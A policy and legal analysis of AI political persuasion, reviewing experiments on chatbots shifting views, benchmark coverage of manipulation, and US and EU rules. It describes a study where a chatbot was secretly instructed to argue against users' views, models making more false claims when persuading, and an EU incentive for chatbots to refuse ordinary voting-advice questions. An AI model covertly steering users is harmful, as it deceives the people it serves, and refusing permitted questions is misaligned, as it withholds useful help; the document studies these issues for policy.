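*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the best evidence that newer models are more dangerous. The study tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition rose by an average of 20.3 percentage points after conversations with the models, and by 13.5 after a human campaign video. This comparison somewhat favours the models, since a typical participant read about 600 words from the chatbot but watched a video of only 30 to 60 seconds. An earlier study with an older model found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

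Even among these models, a single instruction could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5 shifted opinion by 20.4 points when the researchers asked it only to persuade, but by 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. That 9.4-point gap is wider than the 6.9 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, the most and least persuasive models in the same experiment. The instruction to use information made both of those models more persuasive, so the same prompt can have opposite effects on different models.

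Persuasive ability is therefore not limited to the most advanced models, and training computation predicts it poorly. Recent models do seem to be more persuasive than campaign advertisements and expert debaters, so a company could reasonably conclude that they add to the risk. But it would have to test each model, including after the kind of persuasion training a hostile user might apply. Advanced models might also add to the risk by running a whole network of fake accounts with little human help, which the experiments don't test.

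### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that their models had made and rated 81 percent of them as accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

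The models seem to persuade people through the number of claims they make, rather than by misleading them. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims did not predict a larger effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that produces many claims quickly also seems to make more mistakes, but accuracy and persuasiveness do not always move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by almost 5 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

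Facts may matter less for some models than for others. Science in Poland reports that the effect Lin and colleagues measured in Canada fell by more than half when the model could not use facts. Chen and colleagues found no clear association between a conversation's use of sources and numbers and its effect. They did find larger shifts in conversations with calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition. This correlation does not show that calls to action cause larger shifts, since a model may suggest a petition because the person already seems to be changing their mind.

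If falsehood is mostly a by-product, a company could remove every false claim from its model's answers and the model would keep most of its persuasive power. A test for false claims therefore cannot replace a test for manipulation. Accuracy is still worth improving, because people who change their minds should not be misinformed in the process.

### Scoring persuasion without marking an opinion as wrong

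An evaluator can measure persuasion without deciding which side is right, by having the model argue both sides of each issue and counting only movement toward the side it was arguing. Salvi and colleagues did this by reversing the scale for half the participants. On their scale from 1 to 5, a score A became 6 − A if the participant had to defend the proposition, so a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same idea is

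movement = s × (after − before)

where s is +1 if the model argues for the policy and −1 if it argues against.

Suppose a company tests a model on two policies, with a different group of people for each side. The numbers are average support.

| Policy and the model's side | Before | After | Change in support | Movement toward the model's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road charge, for | 42 | 52 | +10 | +10 |
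| Road charge, against | 42 | 34 | −8 | +8 |
| Nuclear plant, for | 55 | 61 | +6 | +6 |
| Nuclear plant, against | 55 | 43 | −12 | +12 |
| Average | | | −1 | +9 |

The model moved people by 9 points on average, counting shifts in either direction (last column). The average change in support is only −1 because opposite shifts cancel out, so that figure alone would make the model look harmless. If people who read leaflets arguing the same sides moved by 3 points, the model's effect beyond that of a leaflet would be 9 − 3 = 6 points. With risk tiers starting at 5 and 15 points, the model would reach the lower tier, and nobody would have to decide whether the road charge or the nuclear plant was a good idea.

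The same figures can reveal a slant, since this model is twice as effective against the plant as for it, but it is harder to say how a regulator should interpret that. Chen and colleagues found that all the models they tested in both directions were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. The cause could be the models, the two issues chosen, or the participants, because each model argued against the participant's existing view, so the two positions were tested on different people. A regulator who required equal scores in both directions would be assuming that the arguments for each side were equally good.

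Choosing the issues also takes judgement, because a company could get a low score by testing only subjects on which hardly anyone changes their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this problem by using hundreds of issues and aiming for a balance of liberal and conservative positions. A regulator could publish a similar list and draw test issues from it at random.

Fact-checking involves more judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. Its ratings of 198 messages had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, which is good evidence that the method works for research. But agreement between checkers does not settle whether a disputed claim is true, and on many political subjects the result depends on which sources the checker trusts.

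Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries they studied. Vargiu and Nai suggest that models have uneven knowledge. Lin and colleagues' finding may well be correct, but a regulator who used an accuracy score to limit a model would restrict one side's arguments more than the other's, and would face the same accusation that American critics already make against the Digital Services Act.

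Google DeepMind's count of manipulative tactics has a similar problem. The researchers had a language model label replies that appealed to fear or guilt, or that maligned a group of people. Some political dangers are real, so deciding whether an appeal to fear is manipulative can require judging how afraid people should be. In the experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views. A company could therefore leave this count out of its risk tiers and still measure how much the model changes people's views, though it might want to discourage the tactics anyway.

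### How well benchmarks cover manipulation

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can score. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the abilities, tendencies and risks in the Code. It reports that 88.2 percent of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, far more than relate to any of the other three specified risks.

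That figure is a very misleading guide to whether companies can test for manipulation. It includes 104,640 questions on whether a model states falsehoods and 56,249 on discriminatory bias. Many of the questions on falsehoods are ordinary exam questions, where a wrong answer counts as a made-up fact. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A model could score perfectly on the rest and still be very good at steering voters with accurate statements.

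Akbulut and colleagues list several more specialised benchmarks, including DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. These benchmarks can show what a model tries to do, but not whether it works on people. Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones, because the model used manipulative tactics more often in conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated artificially than it had with real participants.

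The results of even a good experiment with human participants may not hold for other topics or countries. Akbulut and colleagues found the largest effects on investment choices and the smallest on health, and results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. A company that tested only American adults on one topic would have weak evidence for a claim about elections in 27 EU countries. Benchmarks could still help it decide which models need a full experiment.

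### From paid experiments to real elections

The participants in all these studies had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot, and they also hear from the other side.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot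 and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

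Most conversations gave the chatbot no opening to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one, 40 percent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so the rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the weak result. The covert version may also have said too little, since it typically used 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

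Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch and would lose customers. Their evidence for the second point is modest. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they did not trust it measurably less or send measurably fewer messages. Such a small effect might not deter a company that badly wanted to influence a vote.

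The study is still the best evidence on whether the results of paid experiments carry over to ordinary use, and it suggests that most of the effect does not. This finding applies mainly to a company that secretly steers its own general chatbot. An agency with 5,000 fake accounts can start conversations about politics instead of waiting for voters to bring it up. But voters can ignore a stranger's message, and none of these experiments measures how many would reply or how much they would change their minds.

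None of the researchers measured real votes either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with two experiments on 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

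There was almost no correlation between how much a version of the model changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced, though the researchers had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. If elections work the same way, a model might affect turnout without changing anyone's mind. The Code's entry covers behaviour as well as beliefs, so a company that tested only attitudes would miss part of the risk.

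### Whether the effects are too small to be systemic

Sceptics can make a good case that manipulation does not belong on a list with biological weapons. Few ordinary conversations offer a chance to persuade. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, who tend to be the hardest to persuade. Suspicion also helps to protect users. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased.

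An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the finding on tailoring but contradicts the one on conversation.

A small average effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a fifth of voters used a chatbot that pushed them all toward the same side, and that this raised the side's share of their votes by 1 percentage point. Its total share would rise by 0.2 points and its margin by 0.4. That would reverse only a very close result, but some elections are that close, and no one else could reach a fifth of the electorate as easily as whoever controlled the chatbot. The 1-point shift is doubtful, though, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller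 effect in a high-profile election than on basic income.

The sceptics are therefore fairly convincing about a general chatbot that follows a few hidden instructions. Their evidence is much weaker on campaigns that seek out voters, models trained specifically to persuade, and companion chatbots that people use for years. It does not address the Code's other target, high-stakes decision-makers. A correspondent who slowly wins over one defence minister could do great damage, and average results from thousands of paid volunteers cannot show how likely that is.

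Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how persuasive it is. Companies are well placed to do this because they have the usage records. A company could combine the two measures to estimate the probability of harm, an estimate the Code already requires. A model that was highly persuasive in the laboratory but seldom discussed politics would get a lower estimate than one based on its test score alone.

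## Rules against manipulation, compared by how far they control content

A legislature could require companies only to measure how persuasive their models are, or it could go as far as banning particular statements about candidates. The table ranks seven kinds of rule by the extent to which the state must judge what a model or its user tells people.

| Rule | What the state must judge | What a company would do | US free-speech law | European free-speech law |
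|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | Whether the company ran the test and reported it honestly | Run experiments and publish the results | Probably lawful if the report is purely factual | Probably lawful |
| Telling people they face a machine | Whether a machine was talking and had disclosed it | Add a notice | Probably lawful for commercial chatbots, less certain for political speakers | Probably lawful, and already in force |
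| Limits on personal data | Which data someone used, and with what consent | Ask for consent or stop using the data | Safer if the limits cover every use and not only politics | Probably lawful, and partly in force |
| Bans on covert techniques | Whether someone hid who was speaking or why | Check bulk users and close fake networks | Uncertain, and vague wording could be fatal | Probably lawful if precise |
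| Fraud law | Whether a lie caused someone a loss | Block scams | Lawful | Lawful |
| Duties to filter or refuse | Which answers are dangerous | Train the model to refuse | Probably unlawful for political speech | Depends on proportionality |
| Bans on false election content | What is true | Block or remove the content | Usually unlawful | Possible within narrow limits |

The last two columns are mostly predictions. Courts have ruled on only some of these rules, and rarely in a case about a chatbot.

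### Testing a model and reporting the results

A duty to test governs what a company does in its laboratory. An official would check whether the company recruited enough people, had the model argue both sides and recorded the results accurately, without having to judge the arguments themselves. The constitutional difficulty arises when the company must report the results, because American courts treat forcing someone to speak much like silencing them.

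The leading case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law. The law required large social media companies to tell the state's attorney general twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. The law did not require them to remove any posts, or even to define the categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, nevertheless found that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment.

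The level of scrutiny depended on whether the reports were commercial speech. If a law compels commercial speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, or an easier test where the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial. Otherwise they apply strict scrutiny. California argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure, and the judges replied, "transparency into what?" A report would reveal, for example, whether a company regarded posts about election fraud as misinformation. The judges considered that a political opinion, so they applied strict scrutiny. The law failed because a milder one would have informed users well enough. For example, it could have required a company to disclose whether it moderated a category without having to define it.

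California conceded in a settlement that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a final judgment in March 2025 permanently blocked the provisions on content categories. The Ninth Circuit had left open whether California could still require platforms to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, without mentioning any political category.

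*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a ruling of 9 November 2026 on climate reports, gives a better idea of which reports a state may demand. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations because such reports are factual and "function like product warnings in capital markets". The judges expected the state to lose on requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, because this concerns other people's conduct. They also expected it to lose on a law about climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says this is because the law requires predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the judges were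 divided.

California has also lost a case about risk reports on speech. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the Ninth Circuit in August 2024 blocked a duty to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful speech. xAI has challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. California argues that transparency to the public is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

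A government could avoid the compelled speech problem by running the experiments itself and publishing the results under its own name. If anyone can use the chatbot, the government would need little cooperation from the company.

European courts would probably accept a duty to test and report, since it doesn't restrict what anyone says and serves a recognised aim. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform under the DSA, including the company's argument based on freedom of expression.

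### Adding the Code's manipulation entry to SB 53

If California copied the Code's entry on harmful manipulation into SB 53, the legislature would have to make manipulation a separate risk, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it. Large developers would then have to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and summarise their assessment when they released a new model.

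The state's lawyers would emphasise that the report describes a product. A developer sells access to its model, and the report measures that model's effect: it moved 2,000 test participants by 9 points, while a leaflet moved them by 3. The figure is more like a factory's carbon emissions than a definition of hate speech. The amendment would not tell the company which opinions to call false, and the company could choose not to refuse any political requests. American courts have also long accepted that states have a compelling interest in protecting voters from confusion and undue influence.

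A developer who challenged the amendment would reply that the figures are only a small part of what the entry covers. Since the Code does not define "distortion", each company would have to decide which ways of changing someone's mind are improper, then publish its answer. That answer would be an opinion about political persuasion, very close to the opinions that California could not demand from X. The entry also mentions democratic processes, so the state could hardly claim that the duty is unrelated to any topic.

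The challenger could also use the climate ruling. Most of the harm would come from other people's conduct, such as a foreign agency's decision to use the model, and the company would have to predict both that conduct and how voters would react. To identify commercial speech, the Ninth Circuit usually considers whether the text is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These factors help the state only a little, because a manipulation report refers to a product but isn't an advertisement, and few companies would publish one to win customers.

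Even intermediate scrutiny would require evidence that the reports do some good. In the climate case, the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. There seems to be no comparable study of reports on manipulation. A challenger would cite the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a secretly slanted chatbot barely changed anyone's views.

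The copied entry would therefore probably fail in the Ninth Circuit. The same objection could also be raised against the existing SB 53, because that law already requires developers to make predictions about disasters, and whether AI could cause such disasters is politically disputed. Its supporters could answer that a company can count deaths and property losses without taking a position on how people should form their beliefs.

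A narrower amendment would have better prospects. It could leave out "distortion" and require developers to run a fixed experiment in which the model argues both sides of issues drawn from a public list. Developers would then report past measurements of their own product: how much the model changed people's views, and how much smaller the effect was when it disclosed whom it worked for. The public would not get the company's explanation of what it considers manipulative, which may be the most interesting part of a report under the Code.

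The legislature should also make the new duty severable, so that a court could strike it down and keep the rest of the law. In the climate case, a lower court must now decide whether the emissions law can survive without its provision on suppliers and customers. A legislator who cared mainly about biological weapons would have good reason not to put all of SB 53 at the same risk.

### Telling people that they face a machine

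A disclosure rule adds a statement to a conversation without controlling the rest of it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious, and requires labels on deepfakes. *AI Transparency*, from heise online, describes draft guidelines that cover four categories, starting with interactive systems such as chatbots and voice assistants. A social-media bot counts as interactive if it exchanges messages directly with people. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

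Complying with a disclosure rule costs an honest company little, but the rule may do little against persuasion. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some minds. The rule should work better against fake crowds, because ten accounts that all disclose they are bots no longer look like ten independent opinions, though the people who run such networks are the least likely to comply.

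California has had a narrower law since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Limiting the law to sales and votes spares harmless bots, but it creates a constitutional problem because the rule applies only to certain topics. Requiring every commercial chatbot to identify itself would be easier to defend, because the disclosure is a plain fact about a product. Applying the same requirement to a volunteer's political bot would compel a political speaker to add a statement to their message.

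American courts have been quite protective of such speakers. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, but in 2010 it upheld a requirement that political advertisements on television name their sponsor. A rule requiring a bot to name the drivers' association behind it would fall somewhere between these cases. That disclosure would give voters more information than a notice that the bot is a machine.

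Labels can also spoil satire. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in the Eastern District of California rejected a disclaimer that California required on AI-made parodies. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by lawyers for the creator of a parody video in the case, quotes the judge's objection that the label would "kill the joke" and adds that the required text was too large to fit on the video. Article 50 avoids most of this problem by allowing obviously satirical deepfakes to carry a label that does not spoil the work. A European court would probably find this rule proportionate.

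### Limits on personal data

A regulator can enforce limits on targeting by inspecting records of what data a campaign used and whether people had agreed to its use. Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political advertisements online. It also forbids using sensitive characteristics, such as religion or ethnicity, to profile people for this purpose. A company could comply by asking for consent or by showing everyone the same advertisement.

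Meta and Google instead stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, citing the regulation's complexity and legal uncertainty. The regulation therefore reduced the amount of lawful political speech, although it did not restrict the content of messages. Small parties that relied on cheap online advertising probably lost more than large ones. The gain from limiting the use of personal data may also be modest for chatbots, since personal information made the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments barely more persuasive. Such limits are more useful against campaigns that use personal data to find targets, such as anxious or lonely people.

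The US government's most important victory on this subject concerns limits on data. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government argued that China could collect data on about 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw. A federal appeals court accepted both arguments. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, but relied only on the argument about data collection.

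The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and treated the law as content-neutral, because the concern about data did not depend on what anyone posted. They found that Congress would have passed the law over data alone, so they did not have to decide whether preventing covert manipulation could justify it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not relied on that justification, because people may disagree about whether the same conduct is covert manipulation or editorial discretion. The judgment is final, and in January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance holds less than a fifth.

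The case offers limited support for AI rules because it involved a foreign adversary's control over a single service, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. A limit that applied only to political persuasion would also face difficulty under a 2011 decision, in which the Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing. The law allowed other uses of the same records, so it disfavoured particular speakers and a particular message. A general privacy law would be less vulnerable to that objection.

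Lower courts have upheld some limits on personalisation. A federal judge declined to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds, finding that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that the restrictions violated the First Amendment (Law360, *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*).

### Bans on covert techniques

A ban on covert techniques could forbid one operator from posing as thousands of unconnected residents. The state would have to use payment and login records to prove who ran the accounts and what they hid. A model developer would comply by checking bulk users and coordinated accounts, much as platforms already do under their own rules.

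A ban on inventing people would apply whether a campaign's claims were true or false, but an American court might still reject it. Posing as an invented neighbour is a lie, and the First Amendment protects many lies. The exceptions usually require specific harm to someone or a material benefit to the liar, so the ban would be vulnerable. The state would have a better case against someone who obtained thousands of accounts from a platform under false names, because the lies secured something of value. The ban would also be easier to defend if it covered product reviews as well as politics.

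Vaguely worded rules also risk being blocked in court. In a law on children's privacy, California tried to restrict "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. According to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Injunction In Part In Children's Online Privacy Act Challenge* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept those restrictions blocked in March because they did not clearly describe the prohibited conduct. A ban on "manipulative techniques" would have the same problem unless it precisely listed the techniques.

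European judges also require clear law, but they would have less difficulty with a ban on concealment because an honest speaker could still express any opinion. The AI Act's existing ban on manipulation suits elections poorly because it requires significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy finds that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices give no concrete examples related to elections. The Commission could add some, but it could not remove the harm requirement.

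### Fraud law

In most fraud cases, the state must prove that someone lied and that the victim relied on the lie and suffered a loss. Courts judge whether a statement was true, but typically only a statement about money or goods, and only after somebody has acted on it. American and European law both permit this with little controversy. An AI company would mainly need to block scams and cooperate with investigators, because the person who commits the fraud bears most of the liability.

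Fraud law requires a loss, so it does not apply to most political speech. California argued in *Kohls v. Bonta* that deceiving voters is similar to fraud. The judge disagreed because the state's deepfake law did not require anyone to rely on the content or suffer an injury. A resident who votes against a road charge after reading a false figure of €900 has no claim under ordinary fraud law, because the lie has not cost her money or property.

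Lies about how to vote are the best candidate for an extension of the rules, because officials can check them against the record. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

Prosecutors have had mixed results even here. In 2016 a man posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2025 because the evidence did not prove that he had joined a conspiracy. In 2024 a consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in calls that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression. The federal communications regulator had already fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, a violation it could prove without deciding what the message meant.

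### Duties to filter or refuse

A duty to filter or refuse requires the state or the company to decide which answers are dangerous. Lawmakers have accepted such duties for some subjects. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that California now requires AI companies to have guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm. The European Commission lists a new EU ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In these cases the harm is severe, and a company can recognise most of the forbidden output without making a political judgement.

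Political persuasion has neither advantage, and a legal duty to prevent it would strengthen companies' incentive to over-block. An American court would probably treat such a duty as a content-based rule, and might also treat it as interference with the company's own editorial choices. Masnick (2026) describes how a federal judge in Florida, following the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice*, again treated content moderation by social media companies as protected expression. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection, but users' right to receive information would be at stake either way.

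A general duty to block manipulative political answers would also be hard to defend in a European court, because it would be imprecise and milder measures might work. But regulators can encourage refusals without imposing such a duty, and the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems may do so.

### Refusing and neutral chatbots in the EU's election category

*Recital 62* of the AI Act explains that systems intended to influence elections are treated as high-risk because they could lead to undue external interference with the right to vote and harm democracy and the rule of law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight, among other duties. These requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027.

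The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that, for elections, the draft covers a system only if its provider specifically intends it to affect voters' choice or turnout and people see its output directly. It makes no difference whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group uses the system. European Partnership for Democracy expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

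The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including a chatbot that a party builds to win support and an application that asks people for their views and recommends the party that matches best. An election authority's chatbot that tells voters where and when to vote is outside the high-risk category.

General chatbots are harder to classify because people use them for many purposes. The draft excludes them if they have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. The European Partnership for Democracy reports that the draft gives two examples, a chatbot that says it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral, factual information, such as voting procedures and links to parties' official websites. The organisation infers that a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voter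 advice tool, and wants the Commission to make this explicit.

A company can therefore stay out of the high-risk category by restricting what its model will answer. Suppose the high-risk duties would cost €2 million a year, and European users ask for voting advice 5 million times a year in conversations worth 5 cents each. Answering would bring in €250,000, so the company would save €1.75 million by refusing, even if no official had forbidden it to answer.

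In the Commission's defence, the incentive doesn't favour any party, and a company that wants to advise voters may still do so if it meets the duties. The Act's test is whether a company intends its product to influence votes, and a chatbot's refusal to advise voters is reasonable evidence that the company doesn't. Without some safe harbour, every chatbot that could discuss politics might be high-risk.

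This is still a fairly mild form of content control by incentive, because the lighter treatment depends on the answer's topic and on whether officials consider the answer neutral. A voter who asks which parties would raise the pension age may get a list of websites instead of a careful comparison, which would be more useful and need not favour anyone. An American court would almost certainly treat a similar American rule as content-based. A European court would be more likely to accept the rule, because the company still has a choice and the aim is legitimate, but it could ask why refusal should be one of the approved safeguards.

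The examples also have the odd result that a chatbot that openly compares every party's programme can fall within the category, while a tool that drafts one-sided messages for a party to review and send falls outside it, because voters do not receive the output directly from the system. The Commission could partly correct this by accepting safeguards that leave the chatbot's answer intact, such as explaining how it compares parties, applying the same method to each of them, linking to its sources and disclosing anyone who paid to influence the result.

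### Bans on false election content

A ban on false election content requires the state to decide what is true about politics, often during a campaign. To comply, an AI company might stop its model from producing realistic images or recordings of candidates, and a platform would remove any that users reported.

California's AB 2839 took this approach to deepfakes. It prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and images likely to damage a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an imitation of her voice, challenged the law. In August 2025, the judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* held it unconstitutional.

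The judge accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in preventing this. But the law depended on topic and on truth, and it favoured one viewpoint, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look bad but not fakes that made the same candidate look heroic. Almost anyone who received a forbidden video could sue, even if it had not harmed them. The judge also found the law too vague for speakers to know what it prohibited.

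California's law failed strict scrutiny because the state had narrower options. The Eastern District of California said the state could have covered only lies that cause recognised legal harm, such as voter intimidation, or false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could also have limited lawsuits to candidates whom the speech had actually harmed, or paid for public education and fact-checking. California's expert warned that corrections are too slow for deepfakes, but the judge was not persuaded that they could not work.

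Spoto (2025) reports in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that the same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, that month. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, which conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' content. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists briefs from January and March 2026 but no decision, and the arguments it describes concern AB 2655. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Montana suffered a similar defeat in September 2026, in a case involving a political action committee.

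European law allows somewhat more control of content. Under a French law of 2018, a judge can order measures within 48 hours to stop false claims from spreading online in the three months before a national election. The claims must be inaccurate or misleading and likely to affect the vote, and someone must be spreading them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that it applies only when both the falsity and the risk to the vote are obvious. The law is much narrower than California's because it requires both falsity and a particular method of distribution.

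The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against governments that punished election falsehoods too readily. In 2005 it found that Ukraine had violated the rights of a lawyer whom its courts had convicted for passing on a forged newspaper report of the president's death. In 2019 it ruled for a Polish local candidate whom judges had ordered to correct and apologise for a campaign leaflet, under a procedure that gave them 24 hours to decide. Neither judgment rules out a ban, but a ban is harder to justify if it is enforced quickly or carries heavy penalties, and it is of little use in an election unless it is enforced quickly.

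Even a lawful ban would not reach an operator whose fake residents all quote the true cost of the road charge.
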